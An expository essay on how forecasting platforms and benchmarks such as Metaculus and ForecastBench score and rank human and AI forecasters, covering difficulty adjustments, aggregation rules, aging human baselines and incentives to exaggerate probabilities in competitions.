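Merkle and colleagues fitted the model to Good Judgment Project forecasts from 241 people who had answered nearly all of 133 yes/no questions. They hid 30% of the forecasts and predicted them from the rest. The model explained 43% of the variation in the hidden forecasts. Predictions based only on the question explained about 15%, and predictions based only on the forecaster explained about 5%.

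They also tested how well a person's ability can be estimated from ten forecasts. They estimated ability from ten random forecasts and again from 66 new ones. The average correlation between the two resulting rankings was 0.73 for the item response model, 0.59 for Brier scores standardized question by question, and 0.48 for plain Brier scores. The three methods came in this order in all twenty repetitions.

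This tests consistency, since it compares each measure with a later version of itself. A measure that captured a stable habit, such as boldness, would also pass. The model does seem to capture boldness. Merkle and colleagues found that it rewarded correct extreme forecasts and only lightly penalized wrong ones, which they considered appealing. Its ranking correlated at only 0.43 with the ranking by average Brier score. A contest that used the model would encourage forecasters to overstate their confidence.

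*An IRT forecasting model* (Bo, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) builds an item response theory model around the Brier score, which the forecasters had been told to minimise. It estimates a person's expertise from a weighted sum of their Brier scores, with each question weighted by its discrimination. The same improvement in Brier score counts ten times as much on a question with a discrimination of 3 as on one with a discrimination of 0.3.

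They then checked which measure from the first three years best predicted people's Brier scores in the fourth. Among the 130 people who took part that year, plain Brier scores explained 37% of the variation. Bo and colleagues' estimates, which are weighted by discrimination, explained 39%. Merkle and colleagues' model gave the most consistent estimates, but they explained only 7%.

The improvement could be larger where people answer very different questions. The 241 people in this dataset had each answered nearly every question, so plain averages were already fair. In the whole tournament, about two thirds of the possible forecasts were missing. Bo and colleagues simulated 300 forecasters, deleted up to 80% of their answers and tried to estimate their expertise from the rest. The correlation between estimated and true expertise fell only from 0.97 to 0.88 when the deletions were random, and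 to 0.85 when they depended on the forecaster's skill. These are best-case figures, because the researchers used the same model to generate and analyse the data.

Weighting by discrimination could be a particular problem for AI questions. In Bo and colleagues' data, the model fitted 22 of the 157 questions poorly, and their average discrimination was 0.3, against 2.29 for all questions. The fit was poor for 13 of the 32 questions where the status quo changed, compared with 7 of the 120 where it held. If this pattern holds for AI questions, those with surprising outcomes, such as an AI system solving a problem years earlier than expected, will count least.

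It could also make the score improper. Suppose a question gets half as much weight if it resolves Yes. A forecaster who believes the chance is 20% then minimises their expected penalty by reporting 0.1/(0.1 + 0.8), or about 11%. The early-resolution flaw on Good Judgment Open worked the same way but pushed reports up. An organiser could avoid the problem by fixing the weights before anyone knows the answers.

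### Does ForecastBench's adjustment remove difficulty?

Subtracting the market's Brier score fully corrects for difficulty only if a harder question worsens everyone's score by the same amount. Dominus tested this on 423,396 resolved forecasts. When the market's Brier score on a question was 0.10 higher, the average forecaster's was only about 0.067 higher. The adjustment subtracts the full 0.10, so the average forecaster gains about 0.033 on the harder question without being more skilled. That is nearly twice the 0.0173 by which the superforecasters beat the market.

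Some of this comes from surprising outcomes and would occur even if all questions were equally hard. A price of 90% gets a "difficulty" of 0.01 if the answer is Yes and 0.81 if it is No. When the price is badly wrong, almost anyone who disagreed with it looks good by comparison. Dominus therefore ran a second check that does not use the outcome, sorting questions by how close the price was to 50%. The average forecaster still did best against the market on the questions priced closest to 50%, and the gap between that group and the group priced furthest from 50% was 0.035.

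On a site where people chose their own questions, a mediocre forecaster could exploit this bias by answering only questions priced near 50%. Sempere and Lawsen showed that a raw Brier average creates the opposite incentive, to choose near-certain questions. ForecastBench entrants have to answer nearly everything, so the bias could enter only through differences between rounds. Dominus estimated its effect on the superforecasters, whose questions all came from one round. Strong forecasters show a much smaller gap, of 0.013, and correcting for the mix of questions would barely change the superforecasters' score, from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

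### The Brier Index

Since March 2026 ForecastBench has published its results as a Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100

On the index, a perfect record scores 100 and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 50. Higher is better, which its developers thought decision-makers would find easier to follow. They first wrote that the index was strictly proper because the Brier score is, but published a correction after two readers pointed out that this was wrong.

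On a single question, the square root cancels the square, and the index is 100 minus the gap between the forecast and the outcome in percentage points. Someone who believes 70% and reports 70% expects a score of 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 30 = 58. Reporting 100% raises their expected score to 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70, so the index rewards exaggeration.

The problem shrinks as the number of questions grows, because the average Brier score gets close to its expected value and whatever improves one also improves the other. Kučinskas and colleagues found that with ten independent questions, each with a true chance of 70%, the best probability to report was already very close to 70%. ForecastBench uses hundreds of questions.

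ForecastBench's index ranks forecasters in the same order as their average Brier scores because it averages the scores before taking the square root. A lower average therefore always gives a higher index. Taking the square root of each question's score first could change the order. Suppose two questions both resolve Yes. One forecaster says 60% both times, and the other says 100% and then 30%. Their average Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.245, so the first forecaster wins, with an index of 60 against 50.5. Averaging the index question by question would give 60 and 65, and the second forecaster would win.

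The difficulty adjustment can push a forecaster's average below zero. The index counts any negative average as zero, so two forecasters with negative averages would tie at 100, even if one average was lower.

Comparisons between dates are less reliable. The superforecasters' adjusted market score has stayed at −0.0173 since their forecasts in July 2024, but Dominus found that their published index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August. The index adds the average difficulty back before taking the square root, and that average rose from about 0.056 to 0.077 as harder questions resolved. The index was therefore 100 × (1 − √(0.056 − 0.017)) in April and 100 × (1 − √(0.077 − 0.017)) in August.

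By August, a system from the AI company Cassi AI had passed the superforecasters with a score of 76.6. Comparing that with their April score of 80.3 would wrongly put it almost four points behind. The choice of scale also affects projections. Before the system passed the superforecasters, switching from the Brier score to the index moved the projected date of AI parity with them from March to May 2027, because a trend that is straight on one scale is curved on the other.

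### Is a human baseline from 2024 still good enough?

The biggest claim that depends on these adjustments is from July 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. A test of whether Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate had a p-value of 0.41, which is almost no evidence of a difference. Cassi's system was also the first model to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

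On 21 July 2024, 39 superforecasters answered one set of questions for ForecastBench, and superforecasters had not forecast for it since. No recent system has answered those questions, so on dataset questions recent systems are compared with the superforecasters through a chain of older models, like the one from Dana to Gus. Bastani and colleagues noted in 2025 that GPT-4.5 shared no questions with the superforecasters and that their comparison was entirely extrapolated.

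Linking forecasters through a chain of AI models can bias the comparison. An AI model's knowledge stops at the end of its training, so it gets worse at forecasting as the world changes, but the fixed effects model assumes that its skill is constant. If an old model does badly on new questions, the method overestimates their difficulty and gives too much credit to everyone else who answered them, including the newest models. The Institute limits this bias by leaving a model out of the difficulty estimates once it is more than a year past its training cutoff.

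Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work and so has a stake in the result, objected within days. In *Not So Fast*, it argued that the Institute was comparing systems that keep improving with a two-year-old snapshot of people who had worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally rely on discussion and updating, and Good Judgment cited the Good Judgment Project's experiments, in which teams consistently beat individuals. It also disputed that the market questions tested judgment about unusual events. The Institute's examples included whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, which anyone can later look up in a sports database.

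Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, published three months earlier, described the 2024 round in more detail. The superforecasters faced many questions under severe time pressure, with about eight people on each, whereas a basic client project uses at least 16. The types of dataset question and their source databases are now public, so developers can prepare for them in a way the superforecasters could not.

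The age of the baseline matters most for dataset questions, where the chain of models is longest. On market questions, the superforecasters beat the prices of 2024 by 0.0173, and Cassi's system beat later prices by 0.0220. These margins are comparable if the markets were equally accurate in both periods. If prices have become more accurate since 2024, Cassi's margin was harder to achieve. The conditions in 2024 probably held the superforecasters back, but the study's design also helped them. A reader of Bastani and colleagues pointed out that the design compares a single model with the median of a group, and a group's median is usually more accurate than its individual members.

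The Institute had conceded part of this criticism in its announcement. It listed the age of the baseline as a caveat, said the extrapolation becomes less reliable over time, and called the results more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead. It also promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but had published no results from it by early December. New forecasts on current questions would address the age of the baseline but not Good Judgment's other complaint. Good Judgment warned that repeating the 2024 design would only "reset the clock".

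### Comparing humans and AI on the same questions

Metaculus avoids the problem by having professional forecasters answer around 100 of the same questions as the bots in each of its main AI contests. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question in the summer 2026 contest, a gap that chance could easily produce (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still finished above every bot in the summer contest.

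In July, Good Judgment cited Metaculus' earlier contests as evidence that professionals led by a wide margin. But the latest results, which need no adjustment for difficulty, point towards the Institute's conclusion that the best AI systems and strong human teams are about level. The professionals were Metaculus' own, so the results don't directly test Good Judgment's superforecasters.

Metaculus does need an adjustment to rank AI models released at different times. It compares pairs of models on the questions they share and turns the differences in their log scores into a single skill score for each model, with GPT-4o set to zero. Taking differences cancels out each question's difficulty, as it did for Dana and Eli. Metaculus counts only forecasts from a model's first year, because models get worse as their training data ages.

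*Evolving with Open Worlds* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes how FutureX, another live benchmark for AI forecasters, uses a Bradley–Terry model, which works like chess ratings. Each system has a strength, and a system with a strength of 2 should beat a system with a strength of 1 two times in three. FutureX fits the strengths to weekly head-to-head results over a sliding window, so old wins eventually stop counting. In its basic form, the model records only who won, so a narrow win counts as much as a large one. That makes it less sensitive to a single very bad forecast, but it also discards most of what a probability score measures.

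### Choosing questions on private knowledge

All of these methods assume that a forecaster's decision to answer a question is unrelated to how well they will do on it, after accounting for their general skill and the question's difficulty. This assumption often fails on public sites. Bo and colleagues expect people to favour subjects they know. Merkle and colleagues thought the assumption was unlikely to hold for the full Good Judgment Project data, which is partly why they studied only people who had answered nearly every question.

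Suppose Hana works at an AI company. On one AI question in ten, she has inside knowledge, such as that a product launch has slipped, and her Brier score is 0.10 lower (better) than a typical forecaster's. On the rest, her scores are typical. If she answered every question, the model's estimate of her effect would be −0.01. If she answers only the questions where she has inside knowledge, the estimate is −0.10, ten times her real advantage.

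More data would only reduce the model's uncertainty about that figure, since Hana really does beat everyone on the questions she answers. Perfect estimates of the questions' difficulty would not help either, because her advantage comes from knowing things the other forecasters don't. Bo and colleagues' simulation did not cover this case, because its non-random gaps depended on a forecaster's overall skill, while Hana's depend on what she knows about each question.

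ForecastBench prevents this by not letting forecasters choose their questions, which public sites can't easily do. Hana's score is still useful to someone who wants to know when her company will release its next model, but it is almost no help in judging her forecasts about chip exports or another company's benchmark results.

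## When does activity count for more than accuracy?

A site has to combine each person's scores into one number. Adding the scores favours people who answer a lot of questions, while averaging them favours people who answer a few very well or get lucky. The site must also decide how to treat questions that a forecaster joined late, stopped updating or never answered.

### Totals and averages

Suppose three people forecast on Metaculus and keep their forecasts active the entire time each question is open. A Peer score of zero is average, and higher is better.

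| | Questions | Average Peer score | Total | Average after adding zeros up to 40 questions | Average after adding zeros up to 30 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 300 | +4 | 1,200 | 4 | 4 |
| Jonas | 50 | +15 | 750 | 15 | 15 |
| Kim | 5 | +60 | 300 | 7.5 | 10 |

Iris wins on the total and Kim on the plain average. Jonas wins in the last two columns, which follow the rules Metaculus used before and after the start of 2024.

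Kim could have earned that average by luck. If everyone else says 50% and Kim says 91%, a correct answer earns +60. If all five questions were coin tosses, Kim had a 1 in 32 chance of getting them all right, so about 31 of a thousand people who tried this would match Kim's record.

The total has a different weakness. It can reward activity over accuracy, depending on which score the site adds up. For example, Metaculus awards its Baseline medals by total score, and it reported that the average Baseline score on yes/no questions was +13 in November 2023. At that average, 300 ordinary forecasts earn about 3,900 points, as many as giving nearly 100% to the right answer on 39 questions. Total Peer scores are harder to build up this way because an ordinary forecast earns about zero, so Iris could reach 1,200 only by being slightly better than other people 300 times.

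Until late 2023, Metaculus ranked people by the total Metaculus Points they had earned since joining the site. In 2021 the bloggers Zvi Mowshowitz and Ross Rheingans-Yoo complained that some questions gave points even to people who were as wrong as possible. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* wrote that, as a result, someone who spent one second on each of a thousand questions would outscore someone who spent an hour researching one. Nobody disputed that the scoring rule was proper, but it gave people a reason to answer questions they knew nothing about.

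Anthony Aguirre, the founder of Metaculus, replied that the site becomes more useful as people make more predictions, so it deliberately gave a small reward for taking part. He added that the best strategy for someone entering forecasts in bulk is to repeat the existing prediction, which leaves it unchanged. This is a reasonable defence of the points as a way to attract forecasts, but it implies that they were a poor measure of skill.

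Points also depended on how many people forecast a question. In Metaculus's published formula, the part of the score for beating a 50% guess was multiplied by 60 on a question with 30 forecasters and by 90 on one with 210. The multiplier for beating other forecasters rose from 30 to 90 between the same two question sizes. An equally good forecast therefore earned more points on a popular question about a famous chatbot than on an obscure one about chip exports.

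### Minimum counts and virtual questions

When Metaculus designed its current medals, it first tried ranking people by their plain average Peer score. According to Metaculus, the people at the top had answered fewer than five questions and been extremely lucky. When it then required at least 30 questions, everyone at the top had answered between 30 and 40. Wherever it set the minimum, people who had answered 1 to 20 more questions than required dominated the top ranks.

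Averages over few questions vary more, so the highest averages usually belong to forecasters who have answered just enough questions to be ranked. Requiring a minimum number of questions changes who these forecasters are, but those near the minimum still have an advantage. A minimum of 30 also gives forecasters with a high average a reason to stop once they reach it, and it excludes anyone who has answered 29.

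Researchers often accept these drawbacks. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, studied forecasts from the IARPA tournament. Their comparison of individual forecasters included only people who had answered at least ten questions in a season, with a short written explanation for each. Of 3,533 season records, 1,770 qualified. A study can discard half of its participants to get cleaner data, but a public site that did the same would leave half of its volunteers unranked.

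ForecastBench's minimum is 50 days, counted from a model's first forecasts to its appearance in the table. GPT-5 first took part on 31 August 2025, so it was due to appear on 20 October. According to Dominus, the Institute found that after 50 days, about 70% of the models in the top quarter keep their place there. The wait removes the most extreme early results, but the rankings still change a fair amount afterwards.

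Metaculus chose a softer rule for people. If someone had answered fewer than 40 questions, it added virtual questions with a score of zero to bring the total to 40. Kim's five answers averaged 60, so adding 35 zeros lowered the average to 300/40 = 7.5. The rule excluded nobody and caused no sudden change at the fortieth question.

Statisticians call this shrinkage. When there is little data about a person, the best guess of their skill lies between their own average and the average of the whole group, and it moves towards their own average as data accumulates. For someone with n questions, where n is below 40, the Metaculus rule gives

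adjusted average = (n/40) × own average + (1 − n/40) × 0

Adding zeros to a Peer average makes sense because Peer scores average zero across forecasters. Doing the same to a Baseline average would pull newcomers' scores towards zero, the score of a 50% guess, which is well below the typical +13.

A textbook version multiplies the average by n/(n + k), where k is larger when single questions are noisier and smaller when people differ more in skill. With k = 40, Kim gets 6.7, Jonas 8.3 and Iris 3.5. The order is the same, but the textbook version adjusts everyone's average, by less the more questions they answer. Metaculus stops adjusting at 40 questions, so it treats an average over 41 questions as no less reliable than an average over 300. Forecasters who answer barely enough questions therefore keep some of their advantage.

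Metaculus changed the rule for 2024 and says it now divides the sum of a person's Peer scores by the sum of their coverage, which is the share of each question's open period during which they had a forecast standing. If the total coverage is less than 30, it counts as 30. Forecasting on 20 questions for their full open periods gives a total of 20, and forecasting on 50 questions for half of their open periods gives 25, so both count as 30. Kim now gets 300/30 = 10. The lower minimum makes it easier for a newcomer to rank well, but it also gives more credit to a lucky start. Kim, who answered five questions, ranks above Iris, who answered 300, under both versions of the rule.

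Metaculus also limits how far back the totals and averages go. It groups questions into periods of one, two, five or more years, and everyone starts each period level. It considered medals for three and six months, but found that those periods had so few questions that luck mattered far too much.

### Why an average discourages answers

Below the minimum coverage of 30, the divisor is fixed, so the ranking works like a total and any answer that beats the other forecasters raises a forecaster's score. Kim would rise from 10 to 10.1 by answering a sixth question for +3. Above 30, the ranking works like an average, so an answer that scores below a forecaster's average lowers it. Jonas would fall from 15 to 14.8 by answering the same question for +3.

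Jonas would lose rank by making the site's forecasts better, and Iris may already have lost rank this way. Suppose she scored +15 on 50 questions she knew well, as Jonas did, and +1.8 on each of 250 others. Her total would be 750 + 450 = 1,200 and her average would be 4. That average is 11 points below his, even though she matched him on his kind of question and helped on 250 more.

The 2024 change removed one version of this problem. A forecaster who averages +20 over 40 questions, then joins another halfway through and earns +10, now keeps their average because the new question has a coverage of only 0.5, and (800 + 10)/40.5 = 20. But if they answer from the first day and earn +10 because the question is harder for them, its coverage is 1 and their average falls to 810/41 ≈ 19.8.

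Dividing by coverage also increases the reward for finding abandoned questions. In the earlier example, someone who entered one for the last tenth of its life, after a lab's announcement, scored about +23. If the forecaster with the +20 average finds ten such questions, their average under the old rule is (800 + 227)/50 = 20.5. Under the new rule it is (800 + 227)/41 = 25.0, because the ten late entries add only 1 to the divisor.

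Tournaments divided prize money by coverage as well as accuracy before coverage counted this way toward medals. In a Metaculus worked example with a $1,000 prize pool, a forecaster whose predictions were worse than the community median won $108 because she had 83% coverage. A program that exactly matched the median but had only 42% coverage won $68.

### What daily scoring rewards

Metaculus averages a forecaster's scores over the whole time a question is open. In its example, a question is open for five days and resolves Yes. A forecaster makes no forecast on the first day, forecasts 40% on the second and 70% on the third, forgets about the question on the fourth, and forecasts 80% on the fifth. The daily Baseline scores are 0, −32, +49, +49 and +68, with the 70% forecast still earning points on the fourth day, and they average +27.

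This encourages people to forecast early and keep their forecasts current. Metaculus does it for that reason, since visitors to the site want today's probability. It also rewards routine updates. Suppose a question asks whether any model will pass some benchmark threshold within a year. Lena and Max both think the chance is 30%, spread evenly over the twelve months. Max enters 30% and never updates it. While no model has passed, Lena returns at the start of each month and lowers her forecast to match the time left, reaching 3% in December.

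If no model passes the threshold, Lena's Peer score is about 16 points higher than Max's. If one does, Max may come out ahead, because his forecast stayed higher. Averaged over both possibilities, Lena can expect to gain about 5.5 points on him per question of this kind. That is more than Iris's average lead over other forecasters, even though Lena and Max had the same opinion about AI and she gained the points by adjusting her forecast for the months that had passed.

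A spot score would remove this advantage and give Lena and Max the same result, because it normally counts only the forecast in place when the site reveals the community prediction. The site usually does this two or three days after the question opens, so a spot score on a one-year question measures judgment almost a year ahead.

Spot scores count only the forecast standing at a set time, so nobody has a reason to update or join afterwards. They therefore suit contests in which everyone answers at about the same time. Metaculus uses them to compare AI bots, which it can run on every question as it opens. In one comparison described by Metaculus, the average bot answered 307 of 327 questions, so ranking by total or by average made little difference.

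### When only a Yes can come early

Good Judgment Open's old rule rewarded exaggerated forecasts on questions that can resolve Yes early but No only at the deadline. On a long AI question, such as "Will an AI system do this before 2030?", the exaggeration can be very large.

Suppose the question opened on 1 January 2026 and will run for about 1,460 days, and a forecaster believes there is a 20% chance of a Yes, spread evenly over that time. If a Yes comes on day s, each day's forecast counts for 1/s of the final score. If the answer is No, each day counts for 1/1,460. The forecast for day d therefore has these weights:

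Y = the sum, over every day s from d to the deadline, of (chance of a Yes on day s)/s

N = 0.8/1,460

The best report is Y/(Y + N) under either the Brier score or the log score. On the first day, Y is 0.00117 and N is 0.00055, so the forecaster should report 68%.

| Time since the question opened | Honest forecast | Best report without truncation |
|---|---|---|
| First day | 20% | 68% |
| One year | 15% | 26% |
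| Two years | 11% | 14% |
| Three years | 5% | 6% |

Metaculus prevents this by scoring each day after an early resolution as zero, which it calls score truncation. Every day then counts for 1/1,460, whether or not the question resolves early. On the first day Y becomes 0.2/1,460, and the best report is 20% again. Metaculus describes each day as a separate question whose weight the site has to fix in advance.

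Metaculus calculated the exploit's effect on expected Baseline scores with the example of Alex, who has a 20% chance of losing their job this week and, if they keep it, a 5% chance of losing it at the end of the year. Without truncation, honest forecasts earn +36, while forecasting 99% this week and 5% afterwards earns +68. With truncation, honest forecasts earn +56 and the exploit earns +48.

Truncation rewards honest forecasts, but it gives very little credit to people who foresaw an early breakthrough. Suppose a question is open for 1,460 days and the system does the task after 30. Someone who said 90% from the start has a Baseline score of +85, which is multiplied by 30/1,460 to give +1.7. Someone who said 1% loses only 11.6 points. If the system hasn't done the task by the deadline, the scores count in full, and the same forecasts, left unchanged, get −232 and +99. A ranking built on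 truncated scores therefore depends mostly on questions where the event came late or not at all. If AI progress is faster than most forecasters expect, the people who foresaw it will get little credit. A spot score would count an early Yes in full, and it would not need truncation, because it scores forecasts at one moment, which has the same weight however the question resolves.

The same imbalance can affect a whole leaderboard, depending on which questions have resolved so far. Metaculus describes ten five-year questions, each with a 50% chance of resolving Yes this week and otherwise resolving No after five years. An optimist forecasts 99% on all of them. A week later, about five have resolved, all Yes, and the optimist has a nearly perfect record. Five years later, the other five resolve No and the record is terrible. Metaculus therefore keeps a question in its original medal period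 even if it closes early, so the optimist's early successes and later failures count in the same ranking.

Tests of AI forecasters can go wrong in this way too. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a visitor from 2035 who asks whether people will find alien life before 2040. If the visitor already knows the answer, it must be Yes, because a No can't be confirmed until 2040. Similarly, if a researcher tests a model on "before 2030" questions that have already resolved, a model that always answers Yes would do very well.

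Live benchmarks have a weaker form of the problem. ForecastBench updates its rankings every night as questions resolve. By August 2026, 57 of the 90 market questions that the superforecasters had answered in 2024 had resolved. Among questions with distant deadlines, the first to resolve will tend to be those where something happened. The size of the effect on ForecastBench's rankings is unclear.

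Another solution is to ask when something will happen and score the answer before it does. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026) developed the theory for this at Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, in *On the evaluation of time-to-event, survival time and first passage time forecasts*. On any evaluation date, they compare the forecast with the date of the event or, if it hasn't happened, with the evaluation date. They show how to adapt a strictly proper scoring rule to these provisional scores. A forecaster who gave a spread of dates for an AI milestone could then get a fair interim score in 2027, based on the probability they had given to it not having happened yet. This would be useful for long-range AI questions, because readers want to know now whose forecasts to trust.

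### Scoring a question nobody answered

A total score must include some value for unanswered questions, even if that value is zero. In Metaculus tournaments, a blank earns a Peer score of zero, which is the average. A newcomer to the 2026 contest for AI bots therefore started in the middle of the leaderboard, ahead of every bot with a negative total. This rule is lenient to latecomers, but it keeps the Peer score's incentive to skip questions.

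ForecastBench is stricter, since it requires answers to 95% of the questions and fills in 50% for the rest. A 50% forecast always scores 0.25, and a forecaster who knows the true chance q expects to score q(1 − q), which is never higher than 0.25, so leaving a blank can't improve their expected score.

A blank counts as a 50% forecast, so its expected penalty is (0.5 − q)², where q is the event's probability. The penalty is zero for a coin toss and 0.22 for an event with a 3% chance. Dominus found that half of the benchmark's market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, so most blanks carry a large penalty. In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues reported scores of 0.081 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, where lower is better. If the superforecasters had left a random 5% of their questions blank, their score would have worsened by 0.05 × (0.25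 − 0.081) = 0.008, about two fifths of their lead.

Without the filler, a developer could meet the 95% rule and still skip the 5% of questions on which its model looked least reliable. The filler would also leave a model that answered only a handful of questions near the bottom of the table, even if there were no 95% rule. The combination works because the entrants are programs, which can answer 500 questions in one sitting. On a public site, the same filler would rank a volunteer with excellent forecasts on 50 questions below someone with mediocre forecasts on all 500.

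### Ranking traders by profit

On prediction markets such as Manifold and Polymarket, traders can be compared by how much they have won. Unlike the old Metaculus Points, profit doesn't reward making many careless predictions, and a trader earns nothing by agreeing with the price. Astral Codex Ten contrasted Metaculus with PredictIt, where someone who spent one second on each of a thousand bets would lose a lot of money.

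Profit depends on how much a trader can stake. Suppose a share that pays $1 if a model passes a benchmark costs 40 cents, and the true chance is 50%. A trader who spends $100 on 250 shares makes $25 on average. A trader with the same opinion and $10,000 makes $2,500 on average, provided that enough people will sell at that price. Profit also depends on the number of trades, since a small advantage repeated a thousand times adds up, as Iris's +4 did.

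Speed can matter more than judgment in a prediction market. Someone who reads a lab's announcement and buys at 40 cents before the price jumps to 95 makes 55 cents a share, even if they had no view on the question that morning. Traders can also sell before a question resolves, so they can profit by predicting what other people will soon believe. But a trader who buys and then does nothing keeps the shares and isn't penalized for failing to update, which Metaculus acknowledged as an advantage of markets over its own daily scoring.

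Ranking traders by profit discourages them from correcting prices on long-range AI questions. If a No share on a 2030 question costs 80 cents and a trader is sure it is worth 90, the expected gain is 12.5% over four years, or about 3% a year. That is less than the 5% a year that Astral Codex Ten assumed for the stock market. A skilled trader has good reason to leave the ten-point error uncorrected and put the money into a question that resolves next month.

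Dividing each trader's profit by the amount they staked would remove the effect of a large bankroll, but it would rank traders by an average again. Someone whose only trade was a 2-cent share that paid out $1 would have a return of 4,900% and could rank first unless the site required a minimum number of trades.

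## Why do ranked forecasters report probabilities they do not believe?

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. But many contests pay only the top few places, and honest reporting often doesn't give a forecaster the best chance of finishing there.

To discourage exaggeration, Metaculus gives the example of a forecaster who believes a question has an 80% chance of resolving Yes. Reporting 80% earns an expected Baseline score of +28, compared with +21 for reporting 90% and −34 for 99%. But suppose this is the last question of a contest that pays only first place, and the forecaster is 80 points behind a leader whose score can no longer change. Reporting 80% earns at most +68, so an honest forecaster is certain to lose. Reporting 90% earns +85 if the answer is Yes, which gives an 80% chance of winning. If the answer is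 No, it earns −232, but the forecaster would have won no prize with an honest report either.

### Two forecasters and one question

Forecasters can gain by misreporting even when they are not behind. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) shows this with two people competing on a single question. Suppose Nina believes a model has an 80% chance of passing a benchmark threshold, Omar believes it has a 90% chance, and the better score wins. If both report honestly, Nina wins only if the model fails, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she instead reports anything above 90%, she wins whenever the model passes, which she thinks has an 80% chance.

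A forecaster who believes 80% but reports 91% worsens her expected Brier score only slightly, from 0.160 to 0.172, while her chance of winning quadruples. Switching to another proper scoring rule wouldn't help, because on a single yes/no question every proper rule gives the better score to whoever put the higher probability on what happened.

Nina has to know roughly what Omar will report, and Omar can reason the same way. If he expects her to report 91%, he does better by reporting a higher number, and they push each other towards 100%. The organiser then learns that both expect a Yes, but not that one of them had real doubts.

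### Caring about score and rank together

Most forecasters care about accuracy as well as winning. *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) models two such forecasters reporting on one event, where each one's payoff combines a proper score with a bonus for beating the other. In this model, a forecaster should typically extremize, which means exaggerating the reported probability towards 0 or 1.

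A simplified version shows how the size of the exaggeration depends on the mix. Let w be the weight on winning, so that

payoff = (1 − w) × (1 − Brier score) + w × (1 for a win, 0 for a loss)

Suppose the forecaster has no idea what the rival will say, and treats every probability from 0 to 100% as equally likely. A report of r then beats the rival with probability r if the answer is Yes, and with probability 1 − r if it is No. For a forecaster who believes p, the chance of winning is pr + (1 − p)(1 − r). With a belief of 80%, an honest report wins 68% of the time and a report of 100% wins 80% of the time. Balancing this against the loss of accuracy gives the best report, which can't go above 100%:

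r = p + w(2p − 1) / (2(1 − w))

| Weight on winning | Best report if belief is 60% | Best report if belief is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 80% |
| 10% | 61% | 83% |
| 20% | 62.5% | 87.5% |
| 40% | 67% | 100% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

A mild wish to win therefore causes mild exaggeration, and the effect is larger for people with strong opinions. Lichtendahl and Winkler point out that this exaggeration can make well-calibrated forecasters look overconfident. With a 20% weight on winning, events that a forecaster puts at 87.5% happen only 80% of the time, even though the forecaster's private beliefs are exactly right. A reader who knew the weight could reverse the formula and recover the 80%, but readers of a public leaderboard don't know how much each forecaster cares about winning.

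### Prizes for the top few places

With more rivals, a forecaster has to beat several people at once. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a contest in which a perfect predictor faced 30 rivals of varied skill on five numeric questions, with prizes for the top three. The perfect predictor knew the exact distribution from which the simulation drew each answer.

In Sempere and Lawsen's simulations, the perfect predictor finished in the top three 13.46% of the time when it reported honestly, not much better than the roughly 10% expected from drawing lots. Distorting one forecast raised this to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. With 5,000 simulated contests for each option, chance could explain the difference between 16.2% and 17.3%, but not the gain over honest reporting. The best single distortion moved the centre of one forecast by 50 units, on questions whose typical spread was about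 20, which amounted to a bet on a result that few rivals had covered.

They also simulated ten yes/no questions with 35 players and counted how often each type of player reached the top five. Skilled forecasters who took their forecast closest to 50% and moved it at random to 0% or 100% got there most often. Lucky unskilled players came next, followed by skilled forecasters who moved all their probabilities slightly towards 0% or 100%. Honest skilled forecasters came last.

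Forecasters who believe an event has a 50% chance can improve their odds of a top rank by reporting 0% or 100% at random. An honest 50% always gets a Brier score of 0.25, so it gives no advantage over others who report the same. About half of those who guess at random get a perfect 0 and gain 0.25 on everyone who stayed at 50%. The rest get the worst possible score, 1, but they probably wouldn't have ranked at the top anyway. Even the log score's heavier penalty for confident errors doesn't discourage someone who is paid only for reaching the top five.

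### Do people do this in real contests?

The clearest case comes from an annual contest on the US college basketball tournament run by Kaggle, a site for data science competitions. Entrants give a probability for every possible pairing of teams and may submit up to two sets of forecasts. Andrew Landgraf, a statistician at the research organisation Battelle, won in 2017 against more than 440 competitors, according to Battelle's *The Statistician Way to Win Your College Hoops Bracket*.

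Landgraf explained his method in a Kaggle interview excerpted in the blog post *wisdom of week 20* (2017). He built one model of the games and another of his rivals' submissions, trained on the 2015 entries. He then simulated the tournament and the leaderboard 10,000 times. He drew many pairs of entries from the range that was plausible under his model and, instead of his best estimates, submitted the pair that most often reached the top five, the places that won prize money.

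He put his chance of a prize at 15% with his best estimates alone and 25% with the chosen pair. Some of that ten-point gain comes from having two entries, so it overstates the benefit of the distortion. His one victory doesn't prove that the method works, since by his own estimate it would miss the top five three times in four, but it does show that a skilled forecaster thought the method worth using. Witkowski and colleagues add that he could have put the effort of predicting his rivals into predicting basketball.

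*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) cites Landgraf's win as evidence that successful forecasters exaggerate, along with the contest in Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2022*, where 508 people gave probabilities on 71 questions. Some entrants notice the incentive. One in an Astral Codex Ten contest asked whether a winner-takes-all game with no penalty for bad guesses pushed people towards riskier forecasts than their best-calibrated ones.

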